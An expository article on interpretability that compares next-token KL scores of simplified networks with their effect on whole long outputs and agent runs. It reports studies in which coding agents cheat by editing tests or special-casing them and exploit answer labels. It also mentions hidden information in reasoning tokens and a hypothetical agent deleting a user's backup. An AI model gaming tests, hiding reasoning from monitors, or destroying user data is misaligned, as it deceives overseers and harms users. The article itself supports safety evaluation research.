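# Simplifying a language model: next-token scores versus behavior over long outputs and agent runs

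## What it means to simplify a network, and what counts as relevant detail

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Large models contain billions of adjustable numbers or more, which nobody wrote by hand and nobody can interpret just by reading them. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to explain how such networks work inside. They mostly do this by replacing the network, or part of it, with a smaller or tidier account and checking that the account still behaves like the original. The result is a simplified network, a version of the model that omits, merges or approximates some of the internal detail. A relevance criterion is the rule for deciding which details the simplified network must keep.

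Researchers usually judge a simplified network by comparing its next-token predictions with those of the original. If the predictions barely differ, they treat the missing detail as negligible. But people use language models for answers thousands of tokens long, and for tasks in which the model edits files and runs programs. It is an open question whether detail that barely affects the next token can still change a long answer or the outcome of a task.

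### From one token to a whole run

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and the strength of each connection between neurons is a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Most current models are transformers, networks with an "attention" mechanism that lets the computation at one position in a text draw on earlier positions. The numbers that the layers produce while processing a text are the network's activations, and they vary with the text.

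One pass through the network produces a next-token distribution, which gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability is on "Paris" and a little is on words such as "a" or "located". A separate, very simple program then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to these probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network to get a new distribution, repeating this until it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

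A run is one whole output, from the prompt to the end. If the tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T follow a prompt c, the probability of that run is a product:

p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(x_T | c, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the next-token probability of the token that the sampling program drew. The distribution over whole runs exists only because of the sampling loop; no part of the network computes it. Each factor depends on all the tokens before it, so one different draw near the start changes the context for every later draw.

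Runs have become long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent gain in capability to "reasoning systems", which generate intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Agents, which are language models with tools and an environment to use them in, lengthen runs further. Software around the model scans the output for requests to run a command, open a web page or change a file, carries them out, and adds the results to the text that the network processes next. An agent's run therefore mixes tokens from the model with tokens from the environment. A bad command also has effects outside the text, such as a changed file.

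### Why researchers want a simpler network, and what they build

Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model's weights as "neural code", a kind of program in a form that no programmer can follow. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) likewise expresses the field's hope of reading a network like a computer program, with a description of each part that holds in every context. Many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe this way, even though they seem the natural parts to start from. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

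Researchers simplify networks in several ways. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites the activations at one place in the model as a few active "features" from a much longer list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. A transcoder is similar, but it uses sparse features to predict a component's output from its input. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) set out to replace all the attention and feed-forward components of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with transcoders in order to trace how features combine. A circuit is a set of internal parts that together carry out one recognizable computation, such as continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers test whether a part belongs to a circuit by ablation, which means removing the part, or overwriting its activity with something uninformative, and seeing what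 changes.

Weight decomposition splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple pieces. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) does this for a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices and trains an auxiliary network to estimate which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. A piece counts as unnecessary if shrinking or deleting it doesn't disturb the output. This must also hold for any combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces, and an optimization procedure searches for the combination that does the most damage. If two pieces cancel each other, so that deleting both is harmless but deleting either alone is not, both count as necessary.

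Braun and colleagues are strict about the choice of ablations, but what they try to preserve under those ablations is the model's next-token distribution. They compare it before and after using KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). Turner and colleagues also judge detail by its effect on predictions. They call a connection between features "interference" if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior, and they score connections by how much they affect the model's outputs and how much they help. They hope that removing the interference would leave a sparse model that people can read.

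In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that networks don't need this treatment, because the classic evidence for superposition was misread and researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of the units in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. But Cammarata notes that the estimate depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Someone has to choose that cutoff, so even without a second model, this approach needs a criterion for which detail is relevant.

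The goal of understanding networks completely has also lost support. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose models into parts and explain how the parts interact, now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, citing steady progress toward simpler circuits that stay faithful to the model. Under either goal, researchers must decide which details are relevant. A monitor that inspects a model's activations for signs of misbehavior also discards most of them, and its makers care about what the model does later, perhaps many thousands of tokens later.

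### Relevance relative to an observable

Physicists have worked on a version of this problem for decades, using a method called renormalization. Consider a magnet modeled as a grid of atoms that each point up or down. To describe it at a coarser scale, physicists group neighboring atoms into blocks, replace each block with a single up-or-down arrow, and adjust the strengths of the interactions so that the large-scale predictions stay correct. They then repeat the procedure on the blocks. They call a quantity relevant if its importance grows with each round, and irrelevant if it shrinks toward zero. Because the irrelevant quantities have little effect at large scales, an engineer can predict the pull of a magnet without tracking its atoms.

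In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), a group of physicists and AI safety researchers, propose applying this way of thinking to neural networks. They write that "relevance is not an absolute notion". On their account, a researcher must specify three things before calling an internal feature irrelevant, and interpretability papers often leave these implicit. The first is a scale with a cutoff, which sets how fine the description should be. For example, a small SAE may have a single feature for "scientist" that a larger one splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The second is one or more observables, the measurable quantities that the simplification should preserve. The third is an error budget for each observable, the amount of change the researcher will tolerate.

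Detail is then irrelevant if its influence on the observables stays within the budget. Write O(N) for the value of the observable in the original network N, and ε for the budget. The detail is irrelevant, for this observable and this budget, if

|O(N) − O(N′)| ≤ ε

for every network N′ that differs from N only in that detail. The word "every" makes this a worst-case statement. It covers the rare and possibly catastrophic disturbance as well as the typical one. Greenspan and colleagues call the underlying property separation of scales: fine details can vary within some range without materially changing the coarse behavior that one has chosen to track. They regard a weaker, probabilistic form of the bound as the more realistic goal for now.

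Greenspan and colleagues list next-token prediction as one example of an observable, along with probes of safety-relevant behavior and structural properties of the activations. Their definition gives no special weight to the next token, and the same feature can be relevant to one class of behavior and irrelevant to another. They are also wary of how researchers currently validate decompositions. They argue that any approximation that preserves the model's average prediction error scores well on common tests, so a tool may pick up proxies that predict the output well without reflecting how the model computes it.

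This is still a research agenda, and no tool yet provides such bounds for a large language model. Physics has an obvious scale, distance or energy, along which to coarsen a description. Nobody knows the right scale for a neural network, though Greenspan and colleagues list candidates, including context length. They expect rigorous separation of scales first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and concede that guarantees may weaken in realistic settings. They also borrow a warning from physics about "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink as the description gets coarser but still have a definite effect on large-scale behavior. As an example of detail leaking across scales, they say that a language model's written reasoning may carry hidden information in tokens that look random.

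The definition is useful well before anyone can prove a bound with it, because anyone who uses it has to state which quantities count as large-scale. The next-token distribution is large-scale compared with a single neuron, since it combines the effects of everything the network does in one pass, but it is about the smallest-scale observable in a run of ten thousand tokens.

### From the next token to the end of the run

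Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program until its automated tests pass, and one test keeps failing. At one point in the run, the agent using the original network has a 1-in-1,000 chance of writing a command that makes the test software skip the failing test; otherwise it keeps looking for the bug. A researcher then removes a small internal part of the network, and the chance rises to 1 in 50. If the two networks agree everywhere else, they differ at only one position in a 10,000-token transcript, by 1.9 percentage points, or about 0.0002 percentage points per token on average. Hardly any evaluation based on averages would detect this difference. But if each run contains one such moment, the agent skips the test about 2,000 times in 100,000 runs instead of about 100.

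The opposite error may be worse for an interpretability researcher. If the removed part produced the skipping, the chance of skipping tests might fall from 1 in 1,000 to almost nothing, and the average would change even less. A researcher studying the simplified network would then see an agent that almost never skips tests, and have no reason to look for the mechanism behind the skipping.

The figures in this example are invented, but coding agents do take such shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two standard sets of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions. An agent could then pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the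 altered tasks in one set of multi-file software repairs and 2.9% in a set of self-contained programming problems. In *Chasing the Public Score*, two later models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both exploited accessible answer labels within ten rounds of interaction with a user who pressed for a better score.

Zhong and colleagues also tried four wordings of the prompt, from a loose instruction to pass all the tests to a strict one to stop and report any test that seemed wrong. On the original, unaltered tasks, the wording made no statistically significant difference to performance. On one altered set, changing the wording reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Whether the wording counts as a relevant detail therefore depends on whether we measure benchmark performance or cheating. Because the experiment changed the prompt rather than the network's internals, we can't infer from it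 how a simplified network would behave. But it does show that two setups can look alike on a standard measure even though the agent behaves very differently in each.

There is still a good argument for judging a simplified network by its next-token distributions. Everything a language model does passes through these distributions, and the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities they assign to its tokens. In principle, if a simplified network matched the original distribution exactly in every possible context, its runs would have exactly the original probabilities, including runs in which the agent skips tests. Practical tests, however, tolerate a small error, average it over many positions, and usually measure it on existing text, whereas an agent works in contexts that its own earlier tokens helped to create.

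One could instead make the outcome of the run the observable and rank internal parts by their effect on it, but each measurement would then take many complete runs, while a next-token comparison takes a single pass over a text. The next-token test is attractive because it needs much less computation, so it is important to know how much the outcome can change when the error per token is small.

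## Scoring a simplified network token by token

In the next-token test, a researcher runs the original network and the simplified one over an existing text and records the probabilities that each assigns to the next token at every position. Both networks always receive the text's actual tokens as input, a practice called teacher forcing. If the text continues with "Paris", both receive "Paris" as input for the next prediction, even if the simplified network put more probability on "Lyon". The researcher then computes the difference between the two sets of probabilities at each position and averages it over the text.

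*SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, computes its main loss score on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for a total of about 400,000 predictions. The text can also come from a model. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) mostly let the original models answer a set of prompts, then scored altered copies on those answers.

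### Loss and KL divergence

The simplest comparison looks only at the token that really comes next in the text. The loss at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Over N positions the average loss, also called cross-entropy, is

CE = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

where q is the network's next-token distribution. The loss increase is the simplified network's CE minus the original's, in nats.

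KL divergence takes in the whole distribution. With p for the original network and q for the simplified one, the KL at one position is

KL = Σ p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Because of the factor p(v), a token counts for little if the original network considers it unlikely and the simplified network does too.

The two measures can disagree badly. Take a vocabulary of four words and a text that reads "She takes her coffee with milk". Just before the last word, the original network and two simplified versions of it give these probabilities:

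| Next word | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk (the word in the text) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| sugar | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| cream | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| salt | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| **Loss (nats)** | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| **KL from the original (nats)** | 0 | 1.37 | 0.02 |

Version A has the same loss as the original, even though its most likely next word is "salt" and the original's is "sugar". Version B has a lower loss than the original because it happens to predict this text better, and a small positive KL because its predictions differ slightly from the original's.

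*When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026) connects the two measures by showing that KL is the expected increase in loss when the next token is drawn from the original network's distribution. In the example, "sugar" would be drawn 60% of the time and raise A's loss by 2.48 nats, and "salt" would be drawn 5% of the time and lower it by the same amount, so the expected increase is 1.37 nats. Loss on human text therefore compares the simplified network with what a person wrote, while KL compares it with the original network. KL is the better choice for explaining a network, including its mistakes, because a simplification that repaired some of the original's errors could improve the loss and still describe a different network.

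### From a raw difference to a grade

Few readers know whether a loss increase of 0.2 nats is large, so papers usually rescale it. The most common scale for SAEs is loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

loss recovered = 1 − (CE_SAE − CE_original) / (CE_zero − CE_original)

Here CE_SAE is the loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations, and CE_zero is the loss with those activations set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. SAEBench has a KL score built the same way, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives as 1 − KL_SAE / KL_zero.

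The zero baseline is the weak point. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers read from. Setting it to zero erases everything the network has computed up to that layer, so the loss becomes very large and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

In 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on one layer of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time. Its score against the zero baseline was 98.2%. But GPT-4 with the SAE inserted had only the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues considered this second figure the more natural one. As a formula,

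compute recovered = C(CE_simplified) / C(CE_original)

where C(L) is the amount of training compute needed to reach loss L. Loss falls quickly early in training and very slowly near the end, so a small increase can cancel out most of the training. The measure needs a training curve, or a good estimate of one, and few papers report it.

A stricter baseline also helps. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activations with their average instead of with zeros. The average contains the information common to most texts, so the SAE gets credit only for what is specific to each token.

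A good score is not evidence that the features are real, whatever baseline is used. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions that kept some of their parts at or near random starting values. One version, which could adjust its random feature directions only slightly, closely matched the fully trained SAEs on the loss and KL scores and sometimes beat them.

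Researchers who look for circuits also use KL, but often at a single position. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, works with GPT-2 small and prompts such as a sentence about John and Mary in which Mary gives a drink to someone, where the right continuation is "John". To test a circuit, Khadka runs the network on this sentence but overwrites every connection outside the circuit with its activity from a nearly identical sentence that has a different answer. The circuit faithfulness score is

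f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where both divergences come from the position of the answer, and KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. On prompts that were not part of its training, Khadka's automatic search found a circuit for gendered pronouns with f = 0.997, using 628 of roughly 32,000 connections. For capital cities it reached 0.843 with 753.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the plain KL at the final position. As a control, it compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all 100 of its random sets. This is good evidence that the chosen connections matter for the final-position prediction, but the score doesn't test any other prediction in the prompt.

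### Adversarial parameter decomposition

All these scores depend on which ablations the researcher tries. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless weight decomposition. It has one piece for each training text, which reproduces the network's output on that text and is switched on only for that text. This decomposition scores perfectly, but it is a lookup table that can be built without knowing how the network works. Braun and colleagues exclude it by requiring that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination.

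Their auxiliary network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position, and the method multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is also between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 has strength r, which can be anything from complete deletion to full strength. Training pushes down the KL between the original network's output and the masked network's output under two kinds of r. One kind is random. The other comes from the adversary, the procedure that searches for the most damaging ablations. Further penalties keep the number of important pieces small, discourage pieces that do several unrelated jobs, and make the pieces add up to the original weights.

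Braun and colleagues trained their 67-million-parameter model on part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and decomposed only the 28 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. The result has about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 are important at an average position. How well it reproduces the model depends on what one does with the rest:

| Pieces in use | Loss on held-out text | Pretraining compute recovered |
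|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strength | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.01 nats means that the network gives the correct next token about 1% less probability, in the geometric average, and even that is equivalent to losing nearly a fifth of the training compute. The last row's increase of 0.31 nats means about 27% less probability, but it would still look excellent on the zero-baseline scale. If wiping out the activations left the network guessing evenly among its 50,277 tokens, the baseline loss would be 10.8 nats, and the last row's loss recovered would be 96%.

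Braun and colleagues regard 8% to 27% as a good result next to the 10% for GPT-4, because they replaced weight matrices throughout the network, while the GPT-4 SAE replaced the activations at only one layer. The comparison is loose because their model is tiny and GPT-4 was among the largest of its day. The figures are comparable only if both models were trained with about the same compute efficiency.

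Adversarial ablations damage the network much more than random ones, which give an average KL of about 0.24 nats. A fresh adversary had to use the same ablations for all 128 texts in a batch, so that it couldn't exploit the quirks of a single text. It weakened only pieces that the method had marked as more or less unnecessary. The KL was 0.83 nats after 20 optimization steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, and 25 after 160. A network that guessed evenly among all tokens would have a KL of at most 10.8. The damaged network does far worse because it puts almost no probability on the tokens that the original favors.

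The same thing happens with circuits. In one example, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Braun and colleagues looked for a small set of pieces that worked when the others were scaled down to their estimated importance, and found 14 that predicted the bracket correctly. The 14 failed completely when an adversary chose the strengths of the other pieces. In their post about the method, they argue that this casts doubt on the circuits that most other search methods find, because those methods use random ablations or remove as much as they can at once.

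### What each replacement receives as input

Anyone who replaces several layers at once has to decide what the later replacements should receive as input. Braun and colleagues compared three protocols, with transcoders standing in for the feed-forward blocks of their four-layer model:

- **Clean-input:** every transcoder receives the activations that the original network computed, so errors from earlier transcoders never reach it.
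- **Error-propagating:** every transcoder receives what the modified network computed, including the errors from earlier layers.
- **Single-layer:** the researcher replaces one block at a time and leaves the others intact.

The three protocols gave different scores, so at least some transcoders did not do the same job as the blocks they replaced. Transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18 nats on clean inputs, but by 2.9 to 3.5 nats in the error-propagating test. Transcoders trained on inputs with errors raised it by as little as 0.32 nats on such inputs, but by 1.6 to 2.2 nats on clean ones. They had learned to compensate for errors from earlier transcoders, which are absent from clean inputs. Transcoders trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats when used alone, but by 0.56 to 0.99 nats with all four in place.

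The weight decomposition increased the next-token loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 nats under every protocol. The best transcoders did better than it in the setting they were trained for, which Braun and colleagues attribute to the decomposition not having learned to compensate.

The error-propagating score is the most informative of these about long runs, because it is the only one where the simplified network runs on its own. The clean-input protocol needs the original network running alongside. But even in the error-propagating protocol, errors travel only through the layers and along a prewritten text.

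### Which differences are noise?

An SAE is trained mainly to reduce the distance between the real activations and its reconstructions, in the hope that a small distance means a small effect on the model's predictions. An experiment in early 2024 showed that the effect is larger than expected from the distance. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on about two million tokens of web text. They replaced an activation in GPT-2 small with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original. The reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities significantly more.

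But a step in a random direction may be too weak a comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a step that ignores this pattern probably changes the network's output less. Lee and Heimersheim also took steps along the difference between two real activations, and along the difference between two artificial ones with matching statistics. The average KL was then generally close to the SAE's, though it varied considerably between layers. So the SAE's errors no longer look strange, but they still do about as much damage as realistic changes of the same size.

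They also scaled up the errors and measured how the KL changed. Typically it stayed almost flat at first and then climbed. For SAEs trained directly to keep the KL low, it stayed low for longer and then rose sharply. So even when the KL is low, a slightly larger error can raise it steeply, and measuring the KL at one error size doesn't show how close that rise is.

Some of the remaining differences may not be worth explaining. If the original network gives the correct word much more probability than the simplified one does, the simplification has probably lost something real. If the two differ only in the small probabilities they give to words that fit the context badly, it may have lost only an accident of training. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which is about compressed models, computes KL over only the original's most probable tokens, on the grounds that agreement about tokens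 that would never be sampled doesn't affect what the model writes. That is right when the software forbids unlikely tokens, but with unrestricted sampling, a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is occasionally chosen.

The KL divergence between two models whose training differs only in its random starting point could serve as a noise floor. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) puts this at around 0.1 bits per byte of text for a model with 410 million parameters. At four bytes per token, that is a little under 0.3 nats per token, about the same as the weight decomposition's KL under random ablations. This comparison is only rough because the two figures come from different models.

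Errors below that floor can still matter. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds agree well on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of". They disagree most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. An average allowance of 0.3 nats would therefore permit large errors on the words that carry most of the meaning. Researchers also usually want to explain one particular network, and its peculiarities may be what matters.

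Braun and colleagues run into the same problem with their adversary. In theory, a network can contain more circuits than it has neurons, with only a few in use at any time. Each idle circuit adds a little noise, which mostly cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could delete all the idle circuits that push the output one way and keep all those that push it the other way, so that the noise no longer cancels and the output changes. Braun and colleagues would prefer to call the idle circuits irrelevant, which is one reason their test adversary must use the same ablations on a whole batch. They say they have no satisfying rule for how much robustness to demand. They suggest asking which ablations people will actually perform, and on which inputs, and accept that a description without the idle circuits is only mostly faithful. That is reasonable for editing a model, but harder to accept when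 studying long runs, where a small change in the output at one position might decide the outcome.

### What goes into the average

A next-token score can include delayed effects as well as immediate ones. If a researcher removes a piece of the network throughout a text, the activations at position 10 change, and attention may read them at position 400. Any resulting change in the prediction at position 400 counts equally in the average. The score therefore includes a detail that the network uses only much later, provided the text extends that far, but the texts are often too short. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens in all their experiments, SAEBench uses 128, and the model that Braun and colleagues decomposed has a limit of 512. The circuit scores of Khadka and of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cover a single position per prompt, so they miss effects on every other prediction.

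The average score doesn't measure what happens when the simplified network continues from its own tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with a compressed version that stores its weights in fewer bits. Over 6,531 tokens that the original had generated in response to 15 prompts, the two models ranked different tokens first at 124 positions, or about one in 53. After each disagreement, the test continued with the original's token, whereas in actual use the compressed model would have continued from its own. The test therefore can't show whether such differences accumulate over a run or fade.

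The score also leaves out situations that don't occur in the text. OpenWebText consists of web pages, which probably contain few transcripts of an agent whose tests keep failing. A KL value also may not mean the same thing on a different kind of text. Felicio measured how often the most probable token changes in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, and found that the same KL could correspond to very different rates of change, depending on the model and the text. Felicio then tested three predictions based on KL on program code, which the original analysis had not included, and each prediction failed for at least half of the eight models.

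Felicio traces much of this variation to the averaging. In a text of 100 tokens, a KL of 0.01 nats at every position gives the same average as a KL of 1 nat at one position and zero elsewhere, but the first simplification makes many slight changes and the second makes a single drastic one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a few tokens account for most of the divergence. Felicio found that total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, predicts the number of changed tokens much more consistently. But it is still an average, and it doesn't indicate which changes matter.

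An important change in behavior can add very little to the average KL, as the coding agent from the earlier example shows. If its chance of skipping the failing test rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 and the other options keep their relative probabilities, the KL at that position is 0.016 nats. Averaged over the 10,000-token transcript, that is 0.0000016 nats, about 150,000 times smaller than the weight decomposition's 0.24 nats under random ablations.

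## What a per-token score guarantees about a whole run

A simple identity relates the KL at single positions to the KL between whole runs, so a researcher can use a per-token score to limit how far the probability of any outcome can move. For long runs that limit is usually too loose to rule anything out, although the actual probability may barely change.

### Adding up the KL over a run

Write P for the original network's distribution over whole runs and Q for the simplified network's. The probability of a run is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio P/Q is a sum over positions:

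ln( P(x₁ … x_T) / Q(x₁ … x_T) ) = Σₜ ln( p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) / q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

The KL between the two distributions is the average of the left-hand side over runs that the original network writes. To average the right-hand side, take one position t and hold the prefix (all the text before it) fixed. The average over the original's next token is then the ordinary KL at that position. Averaging again, over all the prefixes that the original might have written, gives the chain rule:

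KL(P, Q) = Σₜ E[ KL at position t ]

where E is the average over the original network's own prefixes.

For example, suppose a run has two tokens and both networks begin with "yes" or "no" at even odds. After "yes" they agree, and after "no" their predictions differ by 0.4 nats. The KL over runs is 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 nats. If both networks began with "no" only once in a thousand runs, the same disagreement would add 0.0004 nats.

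Text that the original never writes has no weight in this sum. If the simplified network puts 1% of its probability on such text, only 99% is left for the original's runs, so the KL is at least −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. The KL reflects the size of that 1%, but it is the same whether the text in it is harmless or disastrous.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because there are infinitely many possible runs. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, recommend sampling runs from the original, computing the full KL at every position, and adding up the results. They prove that this estimate is correct on average. It is also never noisier than the usual method, which averages ln(P/Q) over whole runs and sometimes gives a negative estimate. The simplified network only has to score the runs that the original generated.

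A sample can still miss rare situations. Suppose the networks differ only in one context, by 1 nat, and that context occurs in one run in 10,000. The sum is then 0.0001 nats, and a test on 100 runs has a 99% chance of missing the context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a similar construction in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* to prove that a small KL over runs does not limit the KL in the worst single context.

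The chain rule requires prefixes from the original network's own runs, but most interpretability papers take them from a corpus such as OpenWebText. A simplified network could therefore score perfectly on web pages and still have an arbitrarily large KL over a coding agent's runs. Felicio's tests come much closer to meeting the condition, because they mostly scored models on the original's own answers. To get the KL over a whole run, a researcher still has to use the prompts and sampling settings the model will have in practice, and multiply the average per-token score by the length of the run.

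### When an environment writes part of the run

An agent's run contains tool output as well as the model's own tokens. Let aₜ be what the model writes at step t, oₜ the environment's reply, and hₜ everything before that step. The probability of the run under the original network is

P(run) = Πₜ p(aₜ | hₜ) × Πₜ E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)

where E now stands for the rule by which the environment replies. With the simplified network, q replaces p but E stays the same, so the environment's factors cancel in the ratio P/Q. The KL over runs is then the sum over the model's own tokens only. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make the same assumption about an expert and a learner that imitates it: both act in one environment, and its response depends on the situation and the action, not on who is acting.

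The simplified agent may see quite different tool output if it runs different commands, but the chain rule already accounts for this because the difference starts with the model's tokens. A researcher who scores a transcript should leave out the tool output. If 7,000 of 10,000 tokens are error messages and file listings, a network's ability to predict them has no effect on the run, because they aren't sampled from the network. Including them in the average can make a bad simplification look better or a good one look worse.

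The cancellation fails if the environment responds differently to the two networks even when they have written the same text. A simplified network with extra components might run more slowly and hit a time limit. A monitor that reads activations might interrupt one network but not the other after the same command. A live website might change between the two sets of runs.

### From KL to the probability of an outcome

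Let A be any yes-or-no outcome that can be computed from a finished run, such as "the agent skipped a test". The difference between P(A) and Q(A) can't exceed the total variation distance between the networks' runs, which is the largest such difference for any outcome at all. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, explains two ways to bound it. Pinsker's inequality is

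|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √( KL / 2 )

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL) )

with the KL over whole runs in both. Pinsker's bound is useless above 2 nats, where it allows a difference of more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1, but it is slightly weaker when the KL is small. *On f-Divergences* (2018) puts the crossover at 1.594 nats.

A simplified network with an average KL of 0.001 nats per token would have an excellent score. Over a run of 5,000 tokens, though, the total is 5 nats, and the better of the two bounds is √(1 − e⁻⁵) = 0.997. The guarantee is then useless, because an outcome that almost never happens with the original network could still happen nearly every time with the simplified one.

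One can also start from the guarantee and work back. To hold the probability of every outcome to within 0.01, Pinsker's inequality requires a total of at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, that leaves 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token. The table gives the better bound for several scores and lengths:

| Average KL per token (nats) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
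| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.22 | 0.71 | above 0.999 |
| 10⁻² | 0.71 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

Existing simplifications are far from the upper rows. The weight decomposition of Braun and colleagues has an average KL of about 0.24 nats per token under random ablations. If the average were the same on the model's own runs, the total KL would exceed 2 nats by the ninth token.

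A tighter inequality wouldn't help much in general. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, computed the best possible bound of this type and found that Pinsker's inequality comes close to it when the KL is small. But a researcher who knows how often the original network produces the outcome can do better. The proof of Pinsker's inequality that Canonne presents reduces each run to a yes or no. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the two yes-or-no probabilities can't exceed the KL between the runs, so the researcher can solve for the largest Q(A) that satisfies this limit.

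The improvement is large for rare outcomes. If the original agent skips a test in 1 of 1,000 runs and the total KL is 0.0002 nats, the simplified agent can skip it in at most about 1.8 of 1,000 runs, whereas Pinsker's inequality would allow 11. Showing a total KL below 0.016 nats would rule out the earlier example's rise to 1 in 50.

### One decision, or ten thousand small ones

Large changes in outcome can come from very different patterns of error. Suppose first that every run contains one decision about whether to take a bad action, such as deleting a user's backup. The original network takes it with probability 0.20 and the simplified one with probability 0.01, and they agree about everything else. The KL at that position is

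0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.01) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.99) = 0.43 nats

or about 0.00004 nats per token in a run of 10,000 tokens. Yet the original agent deletes the backup in one run out of five, and anyone who studied the simplified agent would think it happened in one out of a hundred.

The direction of the change also matters. If the original gave the outcome a probability of 0.01 and the simplification raised it to 0.20, the KL would be only 0.18 nats, although the probability would change by just as much. KL averages over the original's choices, so it is higher when the simplified network suppresses something the original often does.

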